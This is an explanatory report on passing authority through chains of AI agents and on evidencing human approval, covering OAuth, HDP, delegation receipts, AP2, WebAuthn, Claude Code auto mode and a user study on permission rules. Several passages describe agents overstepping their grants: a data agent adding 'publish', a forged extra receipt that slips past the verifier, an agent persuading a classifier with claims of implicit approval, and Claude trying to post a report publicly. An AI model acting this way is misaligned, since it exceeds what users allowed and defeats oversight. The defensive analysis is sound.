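These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, such as recruitment, migration and justice. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the agreed date is August 2, 2028.

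## How can authority given in advance pass through several agents?

The legal rules for filings mostly tie a document to one person's login. But an agent may split a job among other agents, and the one that publishes may never have received the person's request.

Suppose Ruth asks a planner agent to tidy her project and put the dataset in the repository as a draft. The planner hands the data work to a data agent, which cleans the files and asks an uploader agent to send them to the repository. Ruth gave her authority once, to the planner. If the uploader then asks to publish, the repository must check what Ruth allowed and whether any agent has added to it since.

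Let *S*₀ be the set of actions Ruth allowed the planner, *S*₁ the set the planner passed to the data agent, and *S*₂ the set the data agent passed to the uploader. Nobody has widened the grant if

*S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. To check this, the repository needs a trustworthy copy of all three sets and a way to compare them.

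### What an OAuth token can express

Many services already let people delegate access through OAuth. When Ruth connects a program to her account, an authorization server asks whether she agrees and, if she does, gives the program an access token. The token is usually limited with OAuth scopes, which are short labels for permissions the service has defined.

Scope labels work for broad requests such as reading a profile, but Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that these labels can't express something as specific as a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. They can also be too broad for work on code. If a code host has a single scope for writing to a repository, a token with that scope lets an agent push a branch, open a pull request and tag a release. Ruth can't use it to let an agent open a pull request while keeping the release for herself.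 She would need a narrower scope, which exists only if the service has created one, as Zenodo did when it separated uploading from publishing.

Rich Authorization Requests replace the label with a structured description. Ruth's agent might ask for this:

```
{
  "type": "code_repository",
  "locations": ["https://code.example"],
  "identifier": "ruth/rounding",
  "actions": ["push_branch", "open_pull_request"]
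}
```

The standard supplies the general format, but each service has to define its own types and the actions they include. The code host would have to define "push_branch" to exclude tags, because a new tag starts a release in Ruth's project.

The lists within one entry multiply. If Ruth's agent asks for two actions at two locations, it gets every combination:

{create draft, publish} × {practice site, live site}

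This authority includes publishing on the live site, even if Ruth only wanted the agent to publish on the practice site. To limit publishing to the practice site, the agent has to send two entries, one for drafts on the live site and one for everything on the practice site.

These descriptions are also hard to compare. An authorization server often has to decide whether a new request covers more or less than an earlier one, and Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to do this. Permission to write may include permission to read on one service but not on another. A general-purpose checker therefore can't determine whether *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀ from the text alone. It would also need to be told, for example, whether "edit record" at this repository includes publishing the record.

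A further OAuth standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a program trade one token for another. When the planner passes work to the data agent, it could use this exchange to get a separate token for that agent. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Ruth to the repository. With delegation, an "act" (actor) claim also identifies the agent acting for her. Actor claims can be nested, so the uploader's token could list Ruth as the subject, the uploader as the current actor, and the data agent and planner as earlier actors.

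The repository must ignore those earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that the standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path across several exchanges, and they propose six ways to do it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common structure for the actor claim. IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) would add a signed receipt for each step, so the repository wouldn't have to rely only on whoever issued the latest token. All three documents are drafts.

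Even a perfect list of actors would show only that the work went from the planner to the data agent to the uploader, not what Ruth requested or what each agent passed on. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes how an agent can stay within its OAuth permissions and still publish content that its owner wanted someone to review first. This happened to Ruth's dataset, and adding two more agents makes it harder to find out where the word "draft" was dropped.

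### A record that travels with the task

The Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) protocol keeps the person's request attached to the work. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, introduced it in March. The October version, which Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, sets out, keeps almost the same format but changes what anyone may do with it. For Ruth's dataset, it would work like this:

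1. An issuer creates a record of the grant. The record contains Ruth's request, preferably in her own words, and how sensitive the data is. It also states whether the agents may use the network or store anything, and when the authorization ends. It can list the tools and files she allowed. The issuer signs all of this.
2. The planner adds a "hop", an entry with its name, the time and a summary of how it understood the task.
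3. The data agent and the uploader each add a hop of their own.
4. An auditor later checks the signatures and compares Ruth's request with each summary.

Dalugoda compares the problem to an intern who goes out for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans. Each agent may have had permission for what it did, but the task changed along the way, and the summaries can show where it changed.

Each new signature covers everything before it. If *σ*₀ is the signature on Ruth's grant and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the signed hops, the signature on hop *n* covers

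(*σ*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ₋₁, content of hop *n*)

Editing the planner's hop therefore also invalidates the signatures on the data agent's and uploader's hops. The auditor can check this offline, years later, with only the issuer's public key.

In the March version, each agent ran a check like this when it received the record, and the last agent checked the whole chain before acting. The check had seven steps, two of which tested whether the record had expired and whether it belonged to the current session. The October version removes those two steps and forbids services from allowing or refusing anything because of an HDP record. A reviewer, Alan Karp, had pointed out that adding a second access check to a service's own gives attackers another target, and that refusals by the second check can look like faults in the service's own.

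This is a reasonable worry for a service whose own permissions are precise, but it doesn't help Ruth, because her repository's permissions were the weak point. An HDP record could show her the next day which agent had turned "draft" into "publish", but by then the DOI would exist.

Dalugoda acknowledges several other limits. The issuer can be software acting for Ruth, so its signature doesn't prove that she saw the record. The issuer also signs every hop, so a hop with the uploader's name on it is evidence only of what the issuer recorded, and the uploader may not have known about it. When agents write their own summaries, the record is only as reliable as the agents. Dalugoda recommends leaving the summaries to a component the agent doesn't control, such as the software that connects the agent to its tools.

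An agent can also act without adding a hop. Because each signature covers only earlier entries, somebody can delete hops from the end and leave a shorter record that still passes verification. For example, the data agent could remove the uploader's hop to hide what the uploader did. An auditor can detect the deletion if the repository keeps a signed receipt with the digest of the record it received.

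HDP's most important gap for a chain of agents is that it records *S*₀ but has no field for *S*₁ or *S*₂. To pass on less authority than it received, an agent has to ask the issuer for a new record. Even *S*₀ can be vague, because HDP lists allowed tools and allowed resources separately. If Ruth lists "create draft" and "publish" as tools and the practice and live sites as resources, the lists don't show which tool goes with which site. Dalugoda plans to combine the lists in a later version and meanwhile advises stating the pairings in the request.

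### Limits that the user signs first

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, starts from a different worry, which is that the operator may give an agent instructions the user never agreed to. If Ruth used a company's hosted agent, the company could change its instructions after she had approved the task. The protocol has five main steps:

1. The operator shows Ruth its instructions, the actions it wants to allow and a time window.
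2. Ruth signs a receipt that lists allowed and forbidden actions, the window and the digest of the operator's instructions.
3. An append-only log, to which people can add entries but not change old ones unnoticed, records the receipt with a time from an independent timestamp service. No agent may start until the log has confirmed the entry.
4. Before each action, software runs up to 15 checks. They include whether Ruth has revoked the receipt, whether her signature is valid, whether the action is on the list and whether the operator's instructions still have the same digest.
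5. An agent that passes work on writes a "sub-receipt" that allows less than its own receipt does.

The log prevents backdating. If the dataset were released by mistake, neither Ruth nor the company could write a receipt the next morning and claim it existed before the release.

Each entry in the lists of actions pairs an operation with a resource, such as "create draft" with one dataset, and ordinary language is not allowed. This lets software compare the lists, although Nelson accepts that a person can still sign a list that permits more than they intend. For example, someone who allows an agent to write to their calendar may not want it to delete every event.

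To help users choose the limits, Nelson proposes a trial run in which the agent works with mock data and software records each action the agent attempts. Ruth then reviews the resulting plain-language list and signs it. If the agent publishes the mock dataset during the trial, "publish" could be on the list, and she would have to notice and remove it. A "guided mode" approves the list automatically, so an operator who used it would get a valid receipt without anyone having read the limits.

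A sub-receipt must allow fewer actions than its parent, so an agent can't pass on exactly the permissions it has. If Ruth allowed the planner only to create a draft, the planner couldn't delegate that job. She would have to give it another permission it doesn't need, so that it could leave that one out when delegating.

The draft is also unclear about reuse. In one place it blocks only simultaneous use of the same receipt, but elsewhere it blocks any second use in the same session. The stricter reading would turn a standing grant into permission for a single action. The inconsistency looks like a drafting error, and it could easily lead two companies to implement the rule differently.

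If Ruth revokes the planner's receipt, she can choose whether to revoke the receipts below it too. If she doesn't, the uploader's receipt stays valid. Nelson recommends that a revocation reach every verifier within 60 seconds, but an agent can register a DOI in less time than that.

By default, the agent's own software runs the checks. Nelson acknowledges that a compromised agent could ignore the result. He proposes running agents in protected hardware, with the operating system blocking any action the receipt doesn't cover. The prototype passes 1,305 tests but only simulates the hardware. For publishing, the repository could run the checks instead.

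### What each design relies on

The two protocols overlap less than their names suggest.

| | Human Delegation Provenance (October version) | Delegation Receipt Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the grant | An issuer, on the person's behalf | The user |
| Who vouches for later steps | The same issuer | The agent that passes the work on |
| What a verifier needs | The issuer's public key | The user's key, the log, a trusted time and the revocation list |
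| Effect on an action | None | Can block it |
| What the grant contains | The request in ordinary language, with some limits | Lists of actions, a time window and the digest of the operator's instructions |

With HDP, Ruth has to trust the issuer completely, because anyone with the issuer's key could forge a grant and every hop after it. Nelson's design relies on Ruth's own key instead. But it checks the signature against the public key in the receipt, so the repository also needs an independent way to confirm that the key is Ruth's. Otherwise, an agent could generate a key, label it "Ruth" and sign anything.

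Nelson and Dalugoda also disagree about long chains. Nelson recommends a limit of three to stop authority from leaking through too many intermediaries, though Nelson's draft is inconsistent about whether this permits two hand-offs or three. Dalugoda argues that such limits backfire because nothing can stop an agent from sharing its credentials with another, so a limit only makes the extra agent invisible. That seems right when all the agents run on the same computer, since the uploader could share its key with a fourth agent and the repository would still detect only three.

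Neither protocol is an adopted standard. Dalugoda's is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on April 9, 2027. Nelson also presented the receipt protocol to an IETF mailing list as an individual, in *Individual Submission*. Its June version expires on December 15, 2026. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) describes the EMILIA Protocol, Schrock's format for approving a single action, as complementary to Nelson's protocol.

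### When the second agent adds "publish"

Suppose Ruth allows the planner to read her project files, edit the manuscript and create a draft of the dataset. The planner gives the data agent permission to read the files and create the draft. The data agent notices that the manuscript needs a working DOI and tells the uploader to publish the dataset. The data agent has permission only for a draft, so it is trying to pass on permission it doesn't have.

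With an ordinary OAuth token, the repository publishes the dataset if the agents share Ruth's own token, but rejects the request if their token covers only drafts. With a Rich Authorization Request, the data agent would have to ask the authorization server for a token that includes "publish". The server should refuse, as long as it treats publishing as separate from editing a draft.

**With HDP**, the data agent can't alter Ruth's request, because the issuer's signature would no longer match. But it can still change the task by adding a hop with the summary "clean the files and have them published". The issuer signs the hop, and every check of the record succeeds. The repository may not use the record to refuse. An auditor who compares Ruth's request with this summary will quickly see where the task changed. If the data agent wrote only "pass the files to the uploader", the auditor would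 have to find the change in the uploader's hop, if that hop was still in the record.

**With the Delegation Receipt Protocol**, the data agent has to write a sub-receipt for the uploader. The three receipts would allow:

*S*₀ = {read files, edit manuscript, create draft}

*S*₁ = {read files, create draft}

*S*₂ = {publish}

The verifier compares *S*₂ with *S*₁, finds that "publish" is missing from *S*₁ and refuses. This is the result Ruth wants, and it comes before the DOI exists.

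However, the check compares a receipt only with its immediate parent. The data agent could exploit this by writing an extra receipt for itself:

*S*₁′ = {create draft, publish}

It signs this receipt with its own key, names Ruth's receipt as its parent and enters it in the log. It then gives the uploader a sub-receipt for {publish}, with *S*₁′ as the parent. The verifier finds that {publish} ⊂ *S*₁′ and that the signature on the extra receipt matches the key in it. It counts the links back to Ruth's receipt but doesn't compare *S*₁′ with *S*₀, because the draft forbids repeating the full check on earlier receipts. So the request passes, although *S*₁′ contains something Ruth never allowed.

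The draft's checks would catch the extra receipt if the data agent used it directly, but the data agent never does. The steps for adding a receipt to the log don't include comparing its limits with the parent's either. Even if Ruth had explicitly forbidden publishing, the data agent could leave her prohibition out of its extra receipt.

This is fairly easy to fix, because the log already contains all the necessary receipts. The verifier should follow the chain back to a receipt signed with a key it knows to be Ruth's, and check at each step that the previous agent signed the hand-off and that the limits didn't grow. A chain of three requires only two comparisons, so skipping them saves little time.

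| Arrangement | Before publication | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared OAuth token that allows publishing | Goes through | The log shows a valid token |
| OAuth token for drafts only | Repository refuses | No DOI to correct |
| HDP, October version | Goes through | An auditor can find the change if the hops are honest and complete |
| Delegation receipts, "publish" added for the uploader only | Verifier refuses | The log shows the refused attempt |
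| Delegation receipts, with an extra receipt for the data agent | Goes through | An auditor can find it by comparing every receipt |

The refusals in the delegation-receipt rows depend on the verifier being between the agents and the repository. If the uploader also has Ruth's full token and the repository doesn't require receipts, the uploader can publish without one.

Dalugoda points to capability systems such as UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) as a better way to enforce the limits. In these systems, each agent signs a certificate that passes some of its authority to the next, and the service receives every certificate in the chain. The certificates could also include HDP's extra information, such as Ruth's original request and each agent's understanding of it. This combination would suit Ruth's case better than either draft alone, because the repository could refuse to publish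 and she could still find out which agent had misread her. The main drawback is that the repository would have to support the certificates, and each agent would need its own key.

### Permission to buy something later

Online shopping raises a similar problem when a buyer wants an agent to pay while the buyer is away. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organizations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. These partners give AP2 much stronger commercial backing than either of the drafts above, though a list of partners doesn't show how many purchases use it.

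AP2 uses signed statements, called "mandates", to record what the buyer allowed. In Google's original design, a buyer who is present signs a Cart Mandate for the exact items and price. A buyer who will be absent signs an Intent Mandate in advance, with conditions the agent must meet. The bank and card network receive a separate Payment Mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

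Suppose Ruth needs a storage drive for her lab. She could sign an Intent Mandate for one drive that costs at most €120, to be bought by Friday. Whatever cart the agent puts together, it has to satisfy

price ≤ €120 ∧ item = storage drive ∧ date ≤ Friday

The agent might choose a slow drive for €119, which the mandate allows but Ruth would have rejected if she had seen it. With a Cart Mandate she would have seen the model before paying, but she would have had to be available when the drive went on sale. The advance mandate saves her time but risks a purchase she doesn't want. The price limit keeps that risk small, since at worst she wastes €120 and has to return a drive.

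### What could replace a price limit?

Most of a purchase mandate has a close equivalent in publishing.

| Limit on the purchase | Equivalent for Ruth's preprint |
|---|---|
| Last date | The same |
| One drive | One preprint |
| Approved shops | Approved servers, with test sites listed separately |
| Type of product | Type of file, or files from one folder |
| Maximum price | No clear equivalent |
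| Exact cart | Exact file and form entries |
| Return for a refund | Correction or withdrawal, though the DOI remains |

The missing price limit is a serious gap, because "at most one preprint" limits how many mistakes the agent can make but not how bad one can be. A preprint with a misspelled title and one with patients' names in a table both count as one preprint, and neither has a price that software could check against a maximum.

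One substitute is to limit how permanent and public an action may be. Kaul and colleagues propose that each service publish a signed description of its actions, including whether others can see the result and whether anyone can reverse it. Their software checks this description, the agent's permissions and rules signed by the owner, and applies whichever is strictest. Ruth's rule could let agents do anything private and reversible but require her approval for the rest. Agents could then create a draft without asking her, but would need her approval to publish it. This depends on the repository describing its actions accurately and on agents being unable to bypass the software.

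Ruth could also borrow from the Cart Mandate, which has the merchant sign the cart before the buyer does. The preprint server could sign a preview of the final PDF, title, authors and licence, and Ruth could then sign it too. She would be approving the page readers will see, and the server couldn't later claim it had received something different.

Advance permission makes more sense for publications that repeat. Suppose Ruth's lab releases temperature readings from the same sensors each week. She could allow one new version every Monday for three months, with the same authors, licence and columns, between 9,000 and 11,000 rows, and no changes to earlier readings. Software can check all of these conditions without asking her. These checks would stop an agent from adding a column of names, but if a sensor drifted by two degrees, the wrong readings would still meet every condition and be published.

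## How can anyone tell that a person approved and understood?

Ruth's approval of the preprint and her standing grant for the sensor readings both depend on a signature made with her key. Like the signature on a commit, it shows only which key was used, not whether Ruth was at her desk, what was on her screen or whether she read it.

### What a touch can show

A password on the key file would only partly protect it from the agent on Ruth's laptop, because signing programs often keep the key unlocked for a while after she types the password.

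WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, can require a physical act for each signature. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out the latest version. The private key belongs to an authenticator, which can be a small USB device or part of a phone or laptop. If the preprint server asked Ruth to confirm something this way, the steps would be:

1. The server sends a challenge, which is fresh random data.
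2. Ruth's browser combines the challenge with the site's address and passes a digest of both to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator waits for Ruth to touch it, enter a PIN or scan a fingerprint.
4. It signs the digest together with some data of its own, including yes-or-no flags for what Ruth did.

The server can then test

Confirmed = Signed ∧ Fresh ∧ Site ∧ Present ∧ Verified

Signed means Ruth's key made the signature. Fresh means the challenge is the one the server just sent, so nobody can reuse an old signature. Site means the signed address is the server's own, so a touch meant for GitHub won't work there. Present means somebody touched the authenticator, and Verified means the PIN or fingerprint was right.

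"Verified" comes closest to identifying Ruth, but W3C warns that several people may know a device's PIN or have registered their fingerprints on it. The server would treat them all as one user.

W3C defines user consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", but the signed data has no flag to show that the person did either. The usual sign of consent is a touch, which looks the same whether or not the person read the prompt.

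### Keeping the key out of the agent's reach

The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. W3C allows software-only authenticators, and notes that data from an authenticator built into the browser may be no more trustworthy than data from the browser itself. An agent with full control of Ruth's laptop might be able to make such an authenticator report a touch that never happened.

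If signing requires pressing a button on a separate device, the agent can ask for a signature but can't provide it. EU rules have a similar aim. Under *Requirements for Qualified Electronic Signature Creation Devices*, a signatory must be able to protect the signing key reliably against use by others.

A signature alone doesn't show what kind of authenticator made it, but when Ruth first registers her key, the authenticator can send the preprint server an attestation of its make and model. The server could then accept approvals only from models with a physical button. It could also check the flag that shows whether the key can be backed up to other devices, because a copy of a synced passkey might be on the computer where the agent runs.

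Ruth would have less reason to leave her credentials within reach if agents had a standard way to log in for her. FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, announced a working group on this in April, along with work on agent payments that draws on AP2. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the aim is for agents to act without holding the user's raw credentials.

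Even with a separate device, a person can approve the wrong request. Ruth might start to log in to the preprint server just as her agent asks the same server to publish. She expects a request to touch her key, so she touches it when one appears. Her touch approves the publication and meets every condition of the test, although she thought she was logging in.

### What was on the screen

The literature on electronic signatures calls the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign". *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues) calls that phrase "intrinsically wrong", because a signer sees only one possible representation of a document's bits. For example, a spreadsheet program might hide a column of patients' names that is still in the file Ruth signs.

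*Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents* (Soderstrom, 2014) proposes signing exactly what the signer saw. That would suit a preprint, which has a fixed number of pages, better than a dataset of 10,000 rows, which Ruth would not read in full. For the dataset, she needs a summary that software computes from the file, such as the column names, the number of rows and the values that changed since the last version.

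Many people sign without seeing even that much. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a thesis on Estonia's electronic identity card, describes "blind signing", in which the cardholder signs a digest supplied by a website and can't verify which document it belongs to. The EU rules say a signing device must not prevent the signatory from seeing the data before signing, but that clause doesn't require the device to display anything.

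WebAuthn has the same weakness. A server could put the digest of Ruth's authorization record in the challenge, but the standard doesn't specify how to show her the record. W3C's draft *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) does specify a display for payments. The browser itself shows the payee and the amount and includes them in the signed data, and a malicious website can't bypass the display.

Nothing equivalent exists for publishing. *Revised txAuthSimple extension* (Lindemann, 2024) pointed out that browsers had no way to show and approve transactions other than payments. The first version of WebAuthn included an optional feature for this, but it required the authenticator to display the text, and most security keys have no screen. Lindemann suggested letting the browser display the text instead.

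Browser makers have reasons for caution. In *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, ve7jtb explained that browser makers accept payment details because these are tightly scoped, unlike free text. Users would also have to understand that the same gesture can now log them in or sign something. mage28 asked for details of a concern about "untrusted text in a trusted UI" because it was holding back the use of passkeys for signing. In *Re-Open "confirmation" discussion (see PR#2020)*, Lindemann (October 2025) asked the WebAuthn group to take up the question again.

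A publication request could be almost as narrowly defined as a payment. The browser could show the action, destination, title and file digest in fixed fields that leave no room for persuasive text. Users would still need to be told that they are signing, but this would answer much of the objection to free text.

Until then, an auditor has to ask what displayed the text. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) states that the auditor needs evidence that the key was under the user's full control and that the user "actually had the ability to see the transaction text". The second depends on whether an attacker could have covered the text with something else. A device with its own screen gives the best assurance, much more than ordinary software on the laptop. But even perfect evidence of this kind shows only that Ruth could have read the text.

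### Who wrote the summary

A trustworthy screen can still show an inaccurate summary. Suppose the agent asks Ruth to approve "the reviewed dataset" while her co-author is still checking it. If she approves, a record of the request is good evidence of what the agent told her but weak evidence of what she knew about the file. The agent may have called the dataset reviewed by mistake, after misreading an email in which the co-author said the first half looked fine.

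Software approvers have a similar problem. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether the coding agent may take an action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to persuade it to make a bad decision, perhaps by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" the action earlier. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions.

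Anthropic thinks this happened partly because the longer transcript let the agent's framing influence the decision. That doesn't prove that framing sways people in the same way, but it would be surprising if it had no effect on them. The data repository should therefore generate the main summary from the file and the requested action, as a preprint server could do for a signed preview. The agent's explanation can appear below the summary, clearly labelled, and the record should state who wrote each part.

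### Ask, allow or block

Agents take far too many actions for a person to examine each one. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode sorts the actions instead:

1. Reading and searching files goes ahead, as does anything covered by a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them in the version history.
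3. Everything else goes to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking, and it reasons more carefully only about actions it has flagged.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic tested the full process on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Classifier's errors |
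|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. A precise authorization record would help because the classifier could check it for the permitted action instead of interpreting a vague phrase.

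In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Users were approving 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the earlier account, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone is not a sign of carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

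A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

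Anthropic had an interest in a good result for auto mode, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might read more carefully. But the gap is so large that it seems unlikely to disappear. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode can also stop unwanted publication. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. If the classifier had allowed it, the report would have been published without any person's approval. An authorization record must distinguish "Ruth approved this" from "software found this consistent with Ruth's request", even where the software detects danger better than a person does.

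### When people write the rules themselves

Another way to reduce requests is to let people set their own rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 remained after exclusions that Yan had fixed in advance.

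Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Yan compared three arrangements:

- In the first group, participants allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, a model had already allowed eight actions, and participants decided the other ten. All seven overreaching actions were among those ten.
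- In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

Yan expected users' own rules to protect them better, but they did worse.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
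|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for overreaching actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with model review was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most necessary actions through. Writing rules didn't reliably save time, though it might over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

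The main reason is that participants rarely decided in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Of the 35 participants, 31 chose "ask" for the "send or publish" category. It covered three messages that the tasks required (a reply to a dinner host, a note to a roommate and a meeting invitation to a colleague) and two actions that nobody had requested. "Ask" was tempting because "never" would have stopped the three useful messages and "allow" would have let both unrequested actions through. The table shows how many of the people who were asked approved the unrequested actions.

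| Unrequested action | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |

People clearly distinguished a phone call from a public post, and the post had the lowest approval rate of the seven overreaching actions in every group. But nearly half of those who had chosen "ask" still approved the post. A rule that took the destination into account could have allowed messages to people the user had named and blocked public posts. Better categories would not solve everything, because 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for private information even though every action in that category was overreach.

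Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the participant then approved it. Some participants may have considered the $12 travel insurance and decided they wanted it, which would ordinarily count as authorizing it. Other approvals are harder to explain that way. Before the session, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant in the group with rules had answered "never" and later received a request for that kind of action. The participant approved the request in 24 of those cases.

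The experiment can't show why the group with rules approved more. Perhaps choosing "ask" made later requests seem already screened. The group also saw only the requests its own rules produced, so its approval rate isn't strictly comparable with the others. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but the main result was similar without them. Nobody risked real money or embarrassment, which probably made approval easier. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence that the approval protected anyone.

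### One request at the right moment

These results support an objection to authorization records in general. If every record needs a human approval, people will receive more requests and read each one less carefully. The records would then prove cryptographically that someone clicked to approve, even though they gave the request little thought.

The usual reply is that an agent should ask for approval only when an action is hard to reverse, so Ruth would have received just one request on the afternoon her dataset came out. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which gives this approach some support. The difference could mean that they read plans more closely, although people may also reject a plan because they would do the job differently.

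The reply is mostly right, but sending fewer requests is not enough. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's experiment, the group with rules received about 40% fewer requests than the group that approved everything, but approved a larger share of the overreaching ones.

A request to publish should look different from routine requests. It could appear on Ruth's phone, with the repository's own preview and a line stating that the DOI will be permanent. A rule that whoever started a task can't approve its result would bring in her co-author, who hasn't spent all afternoon answering the agent's questions. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. A repository could similarly wait an hour after Ruth's approval before registering the DOI.

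A record can hold a little evidence about whether the approver paid attention. If it shows that Ruth signed one second after the preview of a 30-page manuscript appeared, that strongly suggests she didn't read it. A ten-minute interval is weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been doing something else. Ruth's lab could learn more by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally sending its approvers a harmless test request that they ought to refuse. The results would show how careful an approver usually is, but not whether they read a particular request.

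### Who takes the blame

A signed approval can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. An approver who receives 60 requests a day, each with a one-line summary by the agent, has little control in this sense. When something goes wrong, the company that designed the requests can use the approver's signature as evidence that the approver was responsible.

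Sellers of signing systems sometimes present this as an advantage. The FIDO Alliance argues in its paper that buyers who confirm a payment with a fingerprint "cannot credibly deny" having made it. That is fair to a merchant dealing with a dishonest customer, but less fair to a customer whose screen showed something other than the actual payment. Josang and Alfayyadh warn in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a compromised signing platform can wrongly impose liability on signers or wrongly relieve them of it, and that the financial incentives to manipulate such systems can be strong.

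Keeping a copy of what the approver saw would make it easier to assign blame. Suppose Ruth had approved publishing the unchecked dataset. If the stored preview reads "Publish dataset, final version" and omits her co-author's review, the fault may lie with whoever designed the preview and with the agent that called the file final. If it reads "Co-author's review: not complete", Ruth has more to explain. The record should also show how many requests she received that day and whether she had a real option to refuse. An approver has less control than the signature suggests if every refusal brings the same request back a minute later.

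Such a record could tempt companies to protect themselves by showing everything. A repository's operator might put 40 pages of details before the "approve" button and later point out that they mentioned the missing review. The stored copy would at least show that the warning was on page 31. Ruth should receive her own signed copy when she approves, because otherwise the only evidence of what she saw would belong to the organization that may want to blame her.
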